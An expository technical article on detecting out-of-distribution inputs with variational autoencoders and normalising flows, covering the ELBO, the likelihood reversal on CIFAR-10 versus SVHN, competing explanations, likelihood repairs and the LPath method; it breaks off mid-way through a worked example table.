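# Detecting out-of-distribution inputs from an autoencoder's latent path instead of its final likelihood

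## Background: autoencoders, likelihood and the detection task

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of deciding whether an input to a machine-learning model comes from the same distribution as the model's training data. Inputs that do are called in-distribution, or normal, and all others are OOD. The task matters because a trained network returns an answer for any input of the right size, and its answer to an unfamiliar input can be wrong even when its confidence is high. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) considers uses such as running a model on brain recordings. A hospital using such a model would rather have a doctor review an unusual recording than act on an unreliable prediction.

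One family of detectors uses generative models, which learn the distribution of the training data and assign each new input a likelihood. The obvious rule, flagging inputs with a low likelihood, fails badly on some quite simple tests. These failures have led researchers to look at what happens inside the model before it computes the likelihood.

### The task and its assumptions

An unsupervised detector is built using only normal data, without class labels or OOD examples. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) defines the goal in this setting as finding test inputs that lie outside the high-probability regions of the distribution of normal data. The detector scores each input and flags it if the score passes a threshold.

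Supervised detectors drop these restrictions, and many work well. Morningstar, Ham and colleagues (2020), in *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give three reasons to keep them. In many applications the data are unlabelled. Where labels exist, a model that learns to predict them may discard information that would help detect OOD inputs. And a detector trained on particular OOD examples can become overconfident on other kinds of OOD data.

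The detector must also judge one input at a time. Testing a whole batch is easier, because averages over many inputs are less noisy, but it assumes that the inputs are either all normal or all OOD. Morningstar and colleagues note that an earlier batch test gets noticeably worse as the batch shrinks to a single input.

*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) gives the best possible score for detecting OOD inputs, which is the input's density under the OOD distribution divided by its density under the normal one. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other score catches more OOD inputs at the same false positive rate (the share of normal inputs wrongly flagged). Someone building an unsupervised detector can estimate only the denominator. Flagging inputs where the denominator is low is equivalent to using the best score if the OOD density is the same everywhere,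 which isn't guaranteed for real OOD data.

Flagging low likelihoods nevertheless had some early success. Bishop proposed it in 1994, and Morningstar and colleagues recount that a model trained on four classes picked out data from a fifth. They suspect that the success was a coincidence or depended on the low dimension of the inputs, which were vectors of 16 numbers, compared with 3,072 for a small colour image.

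### Autoencoders and variational autoencoders

An autoencoder is a pair of neural networks trained together. The encoder compresses an input x into a short vector z, called the latent code, and the decoder reconstructs x from z. Training minimizes the reconstruction error, the distance between x and its reconstruction, on normal data. Because z is much shorter than x, the networks have to use regularities in the training data rather than simply copy the input.

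A plain autoencoder gives no probabilities. *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced the variational autoencoder (VAE), which does, by treating each input x as the result of a two-step random process. The first step draws a code z from a fixed distribution p(z), the prior, which is usually a standard Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every coordinate. In the second step, the decoder turns z into a distribution over possible inputs, p(x | z). The likelihood p(x) is the average of p(x | z) over codes z drawn from the prior.

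Nobody can compute that average exactly when the decoder is a neural network, because there are far too many codes to try. The encoder narrows the search. For each input it outputs a mean μ and a spread σ for every coordinate of the code, which together define a Gaussian distribution q(z | x) over the codes that could plausibly have produced x. This leads to a quantity that a computer can estimate, the evidence lower bound (ELBO):

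log p(x) ≥ ELBO(x) = E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

The E stands for an average over codes drawn from q(z | x). This reconstruction term is high when the decoder, given a code for x, assigns high probability to x. Its form depends on the decoder. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) shows that, for a Gaussian decoder with fixed variance, the term is the negative squared reconstruction error divided by twice that variance, up to a constant.

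KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution lies from another and is zero only when they coincide. In the ELBO it penalises the encoder for placing codes far from the prior, or for making their spread much narrower or wider than the prior's. When both distributions are Gaussian it has an exact formula, which Kingma and Welling derive:

KL = ½ Σⱼ (μⱼ² + σⱼ² − 1 − log σⱼ²)

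The sum runs over the coordinates of the code. A coordinate with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5 contributes about 0.32. If the mean moves to 2 and the standard deviation stays the same, the contribution rises to about 2.32. The penalty is therefore larger for an input whose mean code is unusually far from zero.

*An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (Kingma and Welling, 2019) shows that the ELBO lies below the true log-likelihood by the divergence between the encoder's approximation q(z | x) and the distribution of codes that the decoder implies for x. An encoder trained only on normal images may approximate this distribution poorly for other images, so the gap may also differ between normal and OOD inputs. Averaging over several codes drawn for the same input narrows the gap, and the estimate converges to the true likelihood as the number of draws grows.

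### The path of one image

Take a colour photograph of a horse, 32 pixels by 32, and a VAE with a 100-dimensional code. On its way to a likelihood the photograph passes through these stages:

1. The input is 3,072 numbers, one for each pixel in each of three colour channels.
2. The encoder turns it into 100 means and 100 spreads. The means give the image's position among the codes of the training images, and the spreads show how precisely the encoder fixes that position. Much fine detail is gone. Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020), in *Likelihood Regret*, point out that this bottleneck forces a VAE to ignore some of the information in an image.
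3. The VAE draws a code from that Gaussian and the decoder expands it to a full-sized image again. Comparing the result with the input, pixel by pixel, shows which parts of the photograph the model can express and which it cannot.
4. The VAE adds up the log-probabilities of all the pixels and subtracts the divergence term. What remains is one number.

The latent path consists of the codes, hidden activations and reconstruction that an autoencoder computes before the final likelihood. A path statistic is any number computed from these, such as the length of the code or the reconstruction error. Researchers often convert the final likelihood to bits per dimension, which is the negative log-likelihood in base 2 divided by the number of pixel values. Lower bits per dimension mean a higher likelihood.

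The last stage discards the most. From the sum alone nobody can recover which part of the image the decoder rebuilt badly, or whether a low value came from the pixels or from the code. Departures in opposite directions can also cancel. Suppose a typical normal image has a reconstruction term of −5,000 and a divergence of 100, so that its ELBO is −5,100. An OOD image with an easy texture and a strange code might have −4,900 and 200. Its divergence is twice the usual value, yet its ELBO is −5,100 as well. (These figures are invented for illustration.)

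Huang, He and Lui (2024), in *Rethinking Test-Time Likelihood*, argue that such cancellation happens in practice. They say the reconstruction mostly reflects pixel textures, while the code's position relative to the prior reflects what the image depicts. In their histograms from a VAE with a 100-dimensional code, photographs of objects and photographs of house numbers are further apart in code length and in reconstruction error than in the ELBO. This is direct evidence, though from only one pair of image sets, that the final sum can obscure a difference that was visible earlier.

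Not every path statistic will work. Older detectors relied on reconstruction error alone, on the assumption that an autoencoder would rebuild unfamiliar inputs badly. But Xiao and colleagues found that VAEs rebuild some OOD images surprisingly well. One trained on pictures of clothing, for example, reproduced handwritten digits. Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, have the same problem. Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026) warn in *DUO* that these models may reconstruct OOD inputs as well as normal ones, or better.

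### Scoring a detector: AUROC

The usual measure of a detector is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of OOD inputs that the detector flags against its false positive rate as the threshold varies. Paplhám and colleagues use a simpler interpretation of the area, as the chance that a random OOD input scores as more abnormal than a random normal one, with ties counting half. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) explains that a perfect detector reaches 1 and random guessing gives 0.5.

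For example, suppose the abnormality score is bits per dimension, and three normal images score 3.1, 3.4 and 3.9 while three OOD images score 3.6, 4.1 and 4.4. The OOD image has the higher score in eight of the nine pairs of one OOD and one normal image (the exception is 3.6 against 3.9), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

If the OOD images instead score 2.2, 2.5 and 3.2, only one pair is in the right order (3.2 against 3.1), and the AUROC falls to 1/9, or about 0.11. An uninformative score would give 0.5. This score separates the two groups as well as before, but it reverses the ranking, so the OOD images look more normal than the normal ones. Changing the score's sign would bring the AUROC back to 0.89, but only if we knew in advance that the sign needed changing.

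### The image sets

Most of the experiments use a few public image datasets. A model learns from the training images of one dataset. The test images of that dataset serve as normal data, and the test images of another dataset serve as OOD data. OOD data are "near" if they resemble the training data and "far" if they do not.

- CIFAR-10 consists of 60,000 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels in ten categories, such as dogs, horses and trucks.
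- CIFAR-100 has images of the same size in 100 categories, which makes it near-OOD for a model trained on CIFAR-10.
- SVHN holds about 100,000 house numbers from Google Street View, also at 32 × 32 pixels; *The SVHN Dataset Is Deceptive for Probabilistic Generative Models* (2023) cautions that a distribution mismatch makes it treacherous for evaluating generative models.
- CelebA contains over 200,000 photographs of celebrities, at a higher resolution, so experimenters who pair it with CIFAR-10 have to bring both to one size.
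- MNIST is a set of handwritten digits in grey, 28 × 28 pixels each.
- FashionMNIST shows items of clothing in the same format as MNIST.
- Flipped copies are a set's own images mirrored left to right or top to bottom, and they are among the hardest OOD data, since a mirrored horse is still a perfectly ordinary picture of a horse.

### The likelihood reversal

In *The Signal in the Noise*, Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) tested whether likelihood can separate CIFAR-10 from SVHN, two datasets that people easily tell apart. The test was a baseline for their own detector, which examines latent codes. They used normalising flows, generative models that map an image to noise of the same size through an invertible function, which lets them compute the likelihood itself rather than a lower bound, as a VAE does. A flow trained on SVHN detected CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 0.980, but one trained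 on CIFAR-10 reached only 0.105 on SVHN images.

The first flow was trained on house numbers (SVHN) and ranked the house number as the more normal image in 98 pairs out of 100. The second flow was trained on the other dataset, but it still ranked the house number as more normal in about nine pairs out of ten. Since both flows tend to rank SVHN as more normal regardless of their training data, the first flow's score of 0.980 is weaker evidence that likelihood works as a detection score than it looks.

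Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, first reported the effect across flows, VAEs and PixelCNNs (which predict an image pixel by pixel). Their flow trained on CIFAR-10 needed on average 3.464 bits per dimension for new CIFAR-10 images and 2.389 for SVHN's house numbers. The difference is about 3,300 bits over 3,072 dimensions, so the typical SVHN image received a density some 2³³⁰⁰ times higher. Its density was also higher than that of the flow's own training images, which averaged 3.386 bits per dimension. The cause is still in dispute. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports that the Diffusion Transformer, a more recent image generator, can also fail catastrophically at OOD detection.

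Changing the sign of the score does not solve the problem, because without OOD examples the builder cannot tell whether the change would help. It would raise 0.105 to 0.895 but lower 0.980 to 0.020. Bomatter and colleagues' CIFAR-10 flow scored 0.496 against CelebA, so the likelihood gave no useful ranking there in either direction.

VAEs show the same pattern on this pair. Huang and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.08 for the ELBO of a VAE trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against SVHN, and 0.99 for one trained on SVHN and tested against CIFAR-10. Results for FashionMNIST against MNIST are less consistent. Xiao and colleagues measured 0.165 with a VAE's estimated log-likelihood, while Huang and colleagues, who built on the same published VAE, list 0.87 for the ELBO. Evidently, details of the model, its training or the likelihood estimate can determine whether the same pair of image sets is ranked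 correctly or backwards.

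## Checking whether the final likelihood can be trusted

A flow trained on CIFAR-10 assigns higher likelihood to images of house numbers than to its own training images, yet it never generates images that look like them. An explanation of this likelihood reversal has to account for both facts. Researchers have proposed several explanations, and the choice between them matters when building a detector, because a better model or an extra statistic would remove some of the causes but not others.

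### Density and the typical set

Probability density is probability per unit of volume, so a small enough region can have a very high density and still contain almost no probability. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) use this to explain the reversal. They propose that house numbers lie in a dense region so small that the model almost never samples from it.

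A standard Gaussian in 100 dimensions, such as the prior of a VAE with a 100-dimensional code, shows the effect. The squared length of a sample is the sum of 100 squared coordinates that each average 1, so the length is about 10. The log-density at distance r from the origin is r²/2 lower than at the origin. At a typical sample it is therefore 50 nats (natural-log units) lower, which makes the density about 2⁷² times lower. But fewer than one sample in ten trillion has a length below 5, because a ball of radius 5 has 2¹⁰⁰ times less volume than a ball of radius 10, and the higher density near the origin only partly offsets this. A detector that flags low densities would still treat the origin as the most normal point.

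Nalisnick and colleagues conclude that a detector should check whether an input lies in the model's typical set. For a single input, this means that its negative log-density is within a small margin ε of the entropy, which is the average negative log-density of the distribution's own samples. For a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ in each of d dimensions, the condition becomes

½ |d − ‖x − μ‖² / σ²| ≤ ε

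and describes a thin shell of radius σ√d. In the example above, the left side is 50 at the origin and close to 0 at length 10. As evidence that image models behave similarly, they cite a FashionMNIST model that gave an all-black image the highest density of any input tested, but never generated one.

A flow's noise vectors should follow a standard Gaussian, so this picture suggests a simple detector that flags images whose vectors have lengths too far from √d. Nalisnick and colleagues tried this on batches of 25 images with Glow, a widely used flow. The detector flagged none of the MNIST batches when Glow was trained on FashionMNIST, and 35% of the SVHN batches when it was trained on CIFAR-10. A test based on the likelihood flagged every batch in both cases. Evidently, OOD images can have noise vectors of ordinary length, so the Gaussian example is a useful illustration but a less accurate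 description of a real flow.

### Errors in the fitted model

In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) reject the typical-set account. They think that the true CIFAR-10 distribution assigns no density to images of house numbers, and that the fitted model's density estimate for them is wrong.

Their main objection concerns a distribution's support, the set of inputs it can produce. If the house numbers in SVHN lay within the support of CIFAR-10, even a perfect model could not separate the two sets without error, and a poor model might do better. They constructed such a case by treating a trained flow as the true distribution and fitting a second flow to 40,000 of its samples. The second flow fitted the samples worse than the first (3.67 bits per dimension against 3.45) but separated them from CelebA faces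 slightly better (an AUROC of 0.98 against 0.96). They find it implausible that real image sets as different as CIFAR-10 and SVHN would behave this way.

They also consider the typical set an arbitrary choice. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, the most probable long sequence of flips is all heads, but the typical set contains only sequences with about 75% heads. Replacing one of these sequences with all heads keeps the set the same size and slightly increases its total probability. So the typical set's small size and high probability give no reason to treat all heads as abnormal.

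A toy example shows how a well-trained model could make the error that Zhang and colleagues suspect. Suppose that 1,000,000 normal images are equally likely and that 10,000 OOD images should have probability zero. A model that mistakenly moves 1% of the total probability to the OOD images gives each of them 10⁻⁶ and each normal image 0.99 × 10⁻⁶, so every OOD image is more likely than every normal one. The error would be hard to notice from the samples or the training loss, because 99 of 100 generated samples are still normal and the average log-likelihood of normal data has dropped by only 0.01 nats. With only 100 OOD images, moving 0.01% of the probability would be enough to make each of them more likely than any normal image.

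Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, prove a related result for continuous densities. For any bounded density and any finite training set, there is another density with the same values on the training images and arbitrarily high values on some other finite set of images. Both densities give the training set the same likelihood, so maximum-likelihood training doesn't favor either one.

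There are two main objections. In *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) argue that poor fit can't be the cause, because flows give some OOD images higher likelihoods than images the flows generated. In the toy example, however, nearly all generated images are also less probable than the OOD ones, so this observation seems compatible with estimation error. In *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, Le Lan and Dinh (2021) question the assumption of separate supports, since adding even slight Gaussian noise to the images would make every image possible under both distributions. Zhang and colleagues concede that nobody can test the assumption.

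Results from other models don't settle the dispute either. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) notes that some energy-based models, which learn a density only up to a constant factor, give these OOD images lower likelihoods. But it also presents experiments in which the same models' densities are inaccurate away from the training data.

In both accounts, the OOD images lie in a small region where the model's density is high. The accounts differ on whether the true density is also high there. If it is, even a perfect model would fail; otherwise, better models should eventually solve the problem. Successful typicality tests can't show which account is right because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, these tests also correct for a model that puts density where there should be none.

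### Local texture and simple images

Neither account explains why the excess density should fall on house numbers in particular. Kirichenko and colleagues looked for the reason in flows built from coupling layers. Each layer hides some pixels and transforms them using the visible ones, and the likelihood is high when the layer predicts the hidden pixels accurately. In the usual checkerboard pattern, every hidden pixel has visible neighbours that are probably a similar colour. Predicting from neighbours works about as well on unfamiliar images as on the training images, and works best on large patches of a single colour.

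Hiding the top or bottom half of the image instead did not remove the problem. A small flow trained on FashionMNIST clothing still predicted the hidden halves of MNIST digits almost perfectly, because earlier layers had encoded information about one half in the other. Narrowing the networks inside the layers helped more: the FashionMNIST flow then assigned digits lower likelihoods than clothing, although a CelebA flow still assigned SVHN slightly higher likelihoods than faces.

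Kirichenko and colleagues also replaced the pixels with 1,792 features from a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A flow trained on the features of CIFAR-10 images reached an AUROC of 0.73 against SVHN, which is better than chance (0.5) but far from perfect. They tested only flows with coupling layers, and hypothesize that their findings extend to other kinds. According to Bomatter and colleagues, both Havtorn and colleagues and Schirrmeister and colleagues also blame low-level features. Schirrmeister and colleagues improved detection by replacing a flow's convolutional layers, which favour local patterns, with fully connected ones, even though the likelihoods got worse.

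Serrà and colleagues found that the likelihood correlates strongly with measures of image complexity, such as the size of an image after PNG compression, and that simpler images get higher likelihoods. Bomatter and colleagues observed the same bias in their flow, which was trained on CIFAR-10. When they pooled the test images of CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the 150 images with the lowest likelihoods all came from CIFAR-10. A detector that flagged those 150 images as out-of-distribution would have been wrong about all of them. Simplicity is probably not a separate cause from local texture, since predictable neighbouring pixels make an image both easy to compress and likely under a flow.

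### Low intrinsic dimension

Kamkari and colleagues describe simplicity geometrically. Around any image, a model's distribution extends in some directions and is extremely thin in others. The number of directions in which it extends is the local intrinsic dimension, which tends to be lower for simpler images.

They illustrate the consequence with a three-dimensional model. Most of its probability forms a flat disc, with standard deviation σ in two directions and a much smaller ε in the third. The remaining small share, δ, forms a distant needle, with standard deviation σ in one direction and ε in the other two. The needle's centre is denser than the disc's whenever ε is smaller than σδ. With σ = 1, ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, the needle's centre is about ten times denser, although the needle produces only one sample in a hundred.

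This also explains why the reversal occurs in only one direction. If the model assigned high density to OOD images more complex than the training data, their larger volume would give them a large total probability, and the model would generate such images.

The resulting detector flags an input if its likelihood or its intrinsic dimension is low. For a flow, it estimates the dimension by counting the singular values of the Jacobian that exceed a threshold. The Jacobian is the matrix that describes how each output pixel responds to small changes in the noise vector. On a flow trained on CIFAR-10, the detector's AUROC was 0.936 against SVHN, up from 0.063 with likelihood alone, and 0.655 against CelebA, up from 0.391. These figures are somewhat too high because, at each false positive rate, they use the pair of thresholds that catches the most OOD inputs, which a builder couldn't pick without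 OOD data. Bomatter and colleagues add that constructing the full Jacobian takes too much computation for the most expressive modern flows.

### The choice of coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh point out that density depends on the coordinates used to describe the data, which would be a problem even with a perfect model. Let x be uniform between 0 and 1, so that 0.1 and 0.9 have the same density. If we record z = x² instead, the density becomes 5 at the first point and 0.56 at the second, though the underlying data are the same. In general, an invertible transformation divides the density by the local change in volume.

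They prove that, under mild conditions, some invertible transformation gives the points almost any chosen densities. Another makes every point equally dense, so neither a density threshold nor a typicality test can distinguish between them. Zhang and colleagues reply that a point with zero density has zero density in every coordinate system. This protects the likelihood only if the supports of the in-distribution and out-of-distribution data do not overlap.

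It is also unclear how much of the observed failures the argument explains. Nearly all image models use ordinary pixel values, and the theorem shows that densities in pixel space are not guaranteed to detect out-of-distribution inputs, but it does not predict that SVHN will receive higher densities than CIFAR-10. It does give a reason to prefer ratios of two densities, because the volume factor cancels.

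### Cancellation inside the ELBO

In a VAE, the two terms of the ELBO can also cancel, and the spread of each term across normal images shows how much evidence is lost. Suppose an OOD image has a reconstruction term 40 nats better than the average for normal images and a divergence term 40 nats worse. Suppose also that the two terms vary independently across normal images, with standard deviations of 20 nats for reconstruction and 8 for divergence. The image is then two standard deviations from the average in reconstruction and five in divergence, which should be easy to notice, but its ELBO is exactly average.

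Adding the terms can weaken a signal even when they don't cancel. If this image's reconstruction term were average, its ELBO would be 40 nats low. That difference is five standard deviations of the KL term but less than two of the ELBO, which has a standard deviation of about 21.5 nats here (the square root of 20² + 8²).

How much cancels also depends on the decoder's assumed variance. If a Gaussian decoder's variance were halved and the reconstructions and codes stayed the same, the OOD image's reconstruction advantage would double to 80 nats. The OOD image would then have a higher ELBO than the average normal image.

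### Repairs that keep the likelihood

Papers on new detectors often compare them with corrections to the likelihood. In the table below, a higher score means a more abnormal input.

| Repair | Score for an input x | Extra requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Typicality test | Absolute difference between −log p(x) and its average over the training data | None beyond the likelihood |
| Likelihood ratio | log p_b(x) − log p(x), where p_b is a background model | A second model and a choice of background data |
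| Complexity correction | −log p(x) − c(x), where c(x) is the compressed size, both in bits per dimension | A suitable compression algorithm |
| Likelihood regret | log p′(x) − log p(x), where p′ is the model after further training on x | Optimisation for every test input |
| WAIC | Variance of log p(x) across an ensemble, minus its mean | Several trained models |

The typicality test flags likelihoods that are unusually high as well as those that are unusually low. Nalisnick and colleagues designed it for batches and set the threshold by repeatedly resampling batches from held-out normal data. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, it flagged 42% of SVHN batches of two images and all batches of ten, at a false positive rate of about 1%. The test can't detect OOD data whose likelihoods match those of normal data. It failed for this reason with Glow trained on CelebA and tested on CIFAR-10, and with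 a PixelCNN trained on FashionMNIST and tested on NotMNIST, a set of letters in the same format. With a VAE instead of the PixelCNN, it flagged 99% of NotMNIST batches of two.

The best possible score depends on the OOD density, which is unknown, so a likelihood ratio uses a guess in its place. According to Zhang and colleagues, Ren and colleagues used a model trained on perturbed copies of the normal data as their guess, while Schirrmeister and colleagues used one trained on a broad collection of images. The ratio is optimal if the guess is right, but any guess leaves it with less power to detect some other kind of OOD data.

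Complexity correction also amounts to a likelihood ratio, with the compressor as the background model. In an invented example, a normal image needs 3.5 bits per dimension under the flow and 5.5 as a PNG, while a simple OOD image needs 2.4 and 3.6. Subtracting the PNG bits from the flow bits gives scores of −2.0 for the normal image and −1.2 for the OOD image. The higher score marks the OOD image as more abnormal, whereas the likelihood alone would have ranked it as more normal.

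Xiao and colleagues introduced likelihood regret, which measures how much an input's likelihood improves when the model adapts to that input alone. The improvement should be small for familiar inputs. The method needs no OOD data, but it requires a separate round of optimisation for every test input.

WAIC, the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion, accounts for uncertainty about the model itself. *Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) justifies such methods in general by arguing that many density models could plausibly explain the same training data, and a single trained model represents only one of them. Choi and colleagues therefore trained an ensemble and penalised inputs on which its members disagreed. Nalisnick and colleagues couldn't reproduce their result. With five Glow models trained on CIFAR-10, the WAIC scores of SVHN images overlapped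 with those of CIFAR-10 images or looked even more normal.

### A rerun on a common flow

Results from different papers are hard to compare because the underlying models differ. Bomatter and colleagues avoided this by training the same kind of flow on each of three image sets and applying several of the repairs to it (with five flows per set for WAIC). The AUROCs were:

| Training data → OOD data | Likelihood | Typicality | Complexity correction | WAIC |
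|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.782 | 0.332 |
| CIFAR-10 → CelebA | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.615 | 0.450 |
| SVHN → CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.729 | 0.745 |
| SVHN → CelebA | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.884 | 0.736 |
| CelebA → CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.688 | 0.224 | 0.609 |
| CelebA → SVHN | 0.179 | 0.656 | 0.077 | 0.449 |

Complexity correction works on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the pair that made the problem famous, but fails badly for flows trained on CelebA. For the CelebA flows, it lowers the AUROC against SVHN from 0.179 to 0.077, making SVHN images look even more normal. Against CIFAR-10, it reverses a moderately useful ranking. Bomatter and colleagues note that Serrà and colleagues had not reported results for models trained on CelebA or SVHN.

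WAIC beats the plain likelihood on only two of the six pairs, and both results are still below 0.5. The ensemble members disagreed about as much on CIFAR-10 as on SVHN, so the variance did little to distinguish the two datasets. Bomatter and colleagues suspect that their flows produce more stable likelihoods than the Glow models in the original work.

Complexity correction and WAIC both average about 0.55 over the six pairs, slightly below the uncorrected likelihood's 0.58. The typicality test averages 0.75 and takes the least computation of the three. It is still worse than guessing on CIFAR-10 against CelebA, where the two likelihood distributions overlap.

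Kamkari and colleagues saw similar losses on easy tasks with a different flow. When they trained it on SVHN and tested it on CIFAR-10, its likelihood reached 0.987, compared with 0.771 for complexity correction and 0.302 for a likelihood ratio. They suggest that researchers fitted these methods too closely to the well-known failures and left out cases where the likelihood already worked. A builder who doesn't know what OOD data to expect needs a detector that handles both kinds of cases.

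### Which causes the latent path can address

Cancellation is the easiest cause to address because a detector can record the reconstruction and divergence terms before the model combines them. In principle, a detector could also identify low intrinsic dimension along the path. Kamkari and colleagues suggest estimating intrinsic dimension in a VAE from the decoder's Jacobian, but they tested their method only on flows and diffusion models.

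The length of the latent code is the obvious path statistic for the gap between density and the typical set, because it can reveal codes that are unusually close to the origin or too far from it. Length alone may not be enough, given the poor results with Glow's noise vectors.

The bias towards local texture is harder to avoid. Kirichenko and colleagues could recognise the edges of an input image in a flow's latent representation, so statistics computed from that representation may reflect the image's appearance rather than its content. A VAE's narrow code discards some of the detail, but the VAE is still trained to reproduce pixels accurately. Features from a classifier would probably carry more information about content, but the classifier would have to be trained with labels.

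Path statistics offer no general protection against estimation error, because they come from the same network as the likelihood and training constrains them only on normal data. Several statistics may not all be wrong on the same input, but this has to be tested.

Using the latent path doesn't remove the dependence on coordinates either, because a latent code is itself a set of coordinates. Le Lan and Dinh show that this dependence remains even when the codes follow a known distribution such as a standard Gaussian. An invertible transformation can swap the densities of a normal point and an OOD point while leaving the overall distribution unchanged.

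Zhang and colleagues prove that essentially any score of a single input does no better than guessing against some OOD distribution. For example, take samples from a two-dimensional standard Gaussian and flip the sign of the second coordinate whenever the two signs differ. All points now lie in two of the four quadrants, but each has the same density under the original Gaussian as before, so the likelihood can't be used to tell the new samples from the old ones. A statistic that records the quadrant would help here but would miss other OOD distributions. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* goes further, arguing that the usual detectors are misconceived from the start.

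### Checks to run on normal data

A builder can check for several of these problems before seeing any OOD input, starting by plotting the likelihoods of held-out normal images to see how widely they vary. The log-density of standard Gaussian noise in d dimensions has a standard deviation of √(d/2), which is about 39 nats, or 0.018 bits per dimension, for a 32×32 colour image. If a flow's likelihoods vary much more than this, most of the variation comes from how the flow stretches and compresses volume, and many different OOD images could fall within the normal range. For a VAE, the builder can instead compare how much the two ELBO terms vary, to see whether one accounts for most of the variation in the total.

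The likelihoods of CIFAR-10 images vary widely. When Bomatter and colleagues compared CIFAR-10 with SVHN, CIFAR-10 images had both the highest and the lowest likelihoods, so the typicality test gave its highest abnormality scores mostly to simple but normal images.

It also helps to plot the likelihoods of the model's own samples. If they differ clearly from those of held-out images, the model doesn't fit the data well. Nalisnick and colleagues found that the likelihoods of generated samples were more spread out. When they used generated samples to estimate the entropy for a FashionMNIST flow, the typicality test's detection rate on NotMNIST batches of ten fell from 69% to 0%.

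The next check is to save each held-out image as a PNG and plot its likelihood against the file size. If the two are strongly related, OOD images simpler than the training data may pass as normal. The likelihood can still detect more complex images, as the flow trained on SVHN did with CIFAR-10. The same plot is useful for any path statistic, because a statistic that also follows file size probably shares the likelihood's weakness.

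Finally, the builder can feed the model simple synthetic images, such as plain black or grey squares and blurred or low-contrast copies of held-out images. Bomatter and colleagues did something similar with CIFAR-10-C, a benchmark that applies 19 kinds of corruption to CIFAR-10 test images. Their flow's likelihood detected all four kinds of random noise with an AUROC of 1.00, but scored only 0.20 on Gaussian blur and 0.19 on altered contrast. The typicality test raised these two scores to 0.68 and 0.69, but would still miss many of the altered images. The likelihood would have looked perfect if tested only on noise, so the synthetic images need to include some that are simpler than the training data.

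## Choosing what to record in a VAE's encoder and decoder

A builder who has found the likelihood unreliable has to choose which of the thousands of numbers in a VAE's latent path to keep. Huang and colleagues keep three in their method, LPath (short for likelihood path).

### From four vectors to three lengths

A VAE with a Gaussian encoder and decoder computes its likelihood estimate from four vectors: the mean and spread of the code, and the mean and spread of the pixels. Huang and colleagues call these the VAE's minimal sufficient statistics. In classical statistics, a summary of the data is sufficient if it keeps all the information the data contain about a model's parameters, and minimal if no coarser summary is also sufficient. By this argument, the hidden activations add no information, so LPath does not record them. The decoder's spread is usually a constant, which leaves three vectors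 to record.

The sufficiency argument doesn't prove that the hidden activations are useless. Sufficiency concerns the parameters of a model we already accept, while OOD detection tests whether the model applies to the input at all. Statisticians who check a model's fit often look at what the sufficient statistics leave out. The principle is still a reasonable way to narrow down what to record.

The three vectors are still too long for a classical outlier detector, so LPath reduces each one to a length:

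u(x) = ‖x − x̂‖  (reconstruction error)

v(x) = ‖μ(x)‖  (length of the code mean)

w(x) = ‖σ(x)‖  (length of the code spread)

Here x̂ is the decoder's output for the mean code μ(x), so the three numbers involve no random sampling.

The detector uses v to approximate how far an input's code lies from the codes of normal data, because measuring that distance directly would mean comparing the code with many stored codes. Huang and colleagues approximate the distance by the difference between v and r₀, because the code means of normal images in their VAEs lie close to a sphere of some radius r₀ around the origin. Subtracting r₀ is unnecessary, because a later step learns which lengths are normal.

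This shortcut can miss OOD inputs. Codes whose lengths differ by 3 are at least 3 apart, but codes of equal length can also be far apart. For example, (3, 0) and (0, 3) both have length 3 but lie 4.2 apart. An OOD input will therefore have an ordinary v if its code has an ordinary length, even if the code points in a direction that no normal code takes.

LPath's numbers are closely related to the ELBO. For a decoder with constant variance s², a code of m dimensions and a standard Gaussian prior,

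ELBO ≈ −u² / 2s² − ½ (v² + w² − m − Σⱼ log σⱼ²) + constant

(The match is only approximate because the ELBO averages over sampled codes.) LPath thus records nearly the same ingredients as the ELBO but doesn't add them up. The whole procedure has two stages, training a VAE and then fitting an outlier detector to its statistics:

1. Train the VAE on normal data.
2. Compute u, v and w for every training image.
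3. Rescale each statistic so that its values on the training data follow a standard Gaussian, and remove the correlations between the statistics.
4. Fit an outlier detector to the results. Huang and colleagues mainly use COPOD, a standard method that looks for values in the tails of the training distribution.
5. For a new input, compute the same three numbers and compare its outlier score with those of the training images.

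Changing the training objective to push the codes closer to a sphere of radius √m made no significant difference to the AUROC.

### A worked example

The table traces a typical normal input and a plain grey OOD input through a hypothetical VAE with four-pixel inputs and a two-dimensional code.

| | Normal input | Grey input |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels x | (0.9, 0.1, 0.8, 0.2) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) |
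| Code mean μ | (1.2, −0.5) | (0.3, 0.4) |
| Code spread σ | (0.3, 0.4) | (0.6, 0.8) |
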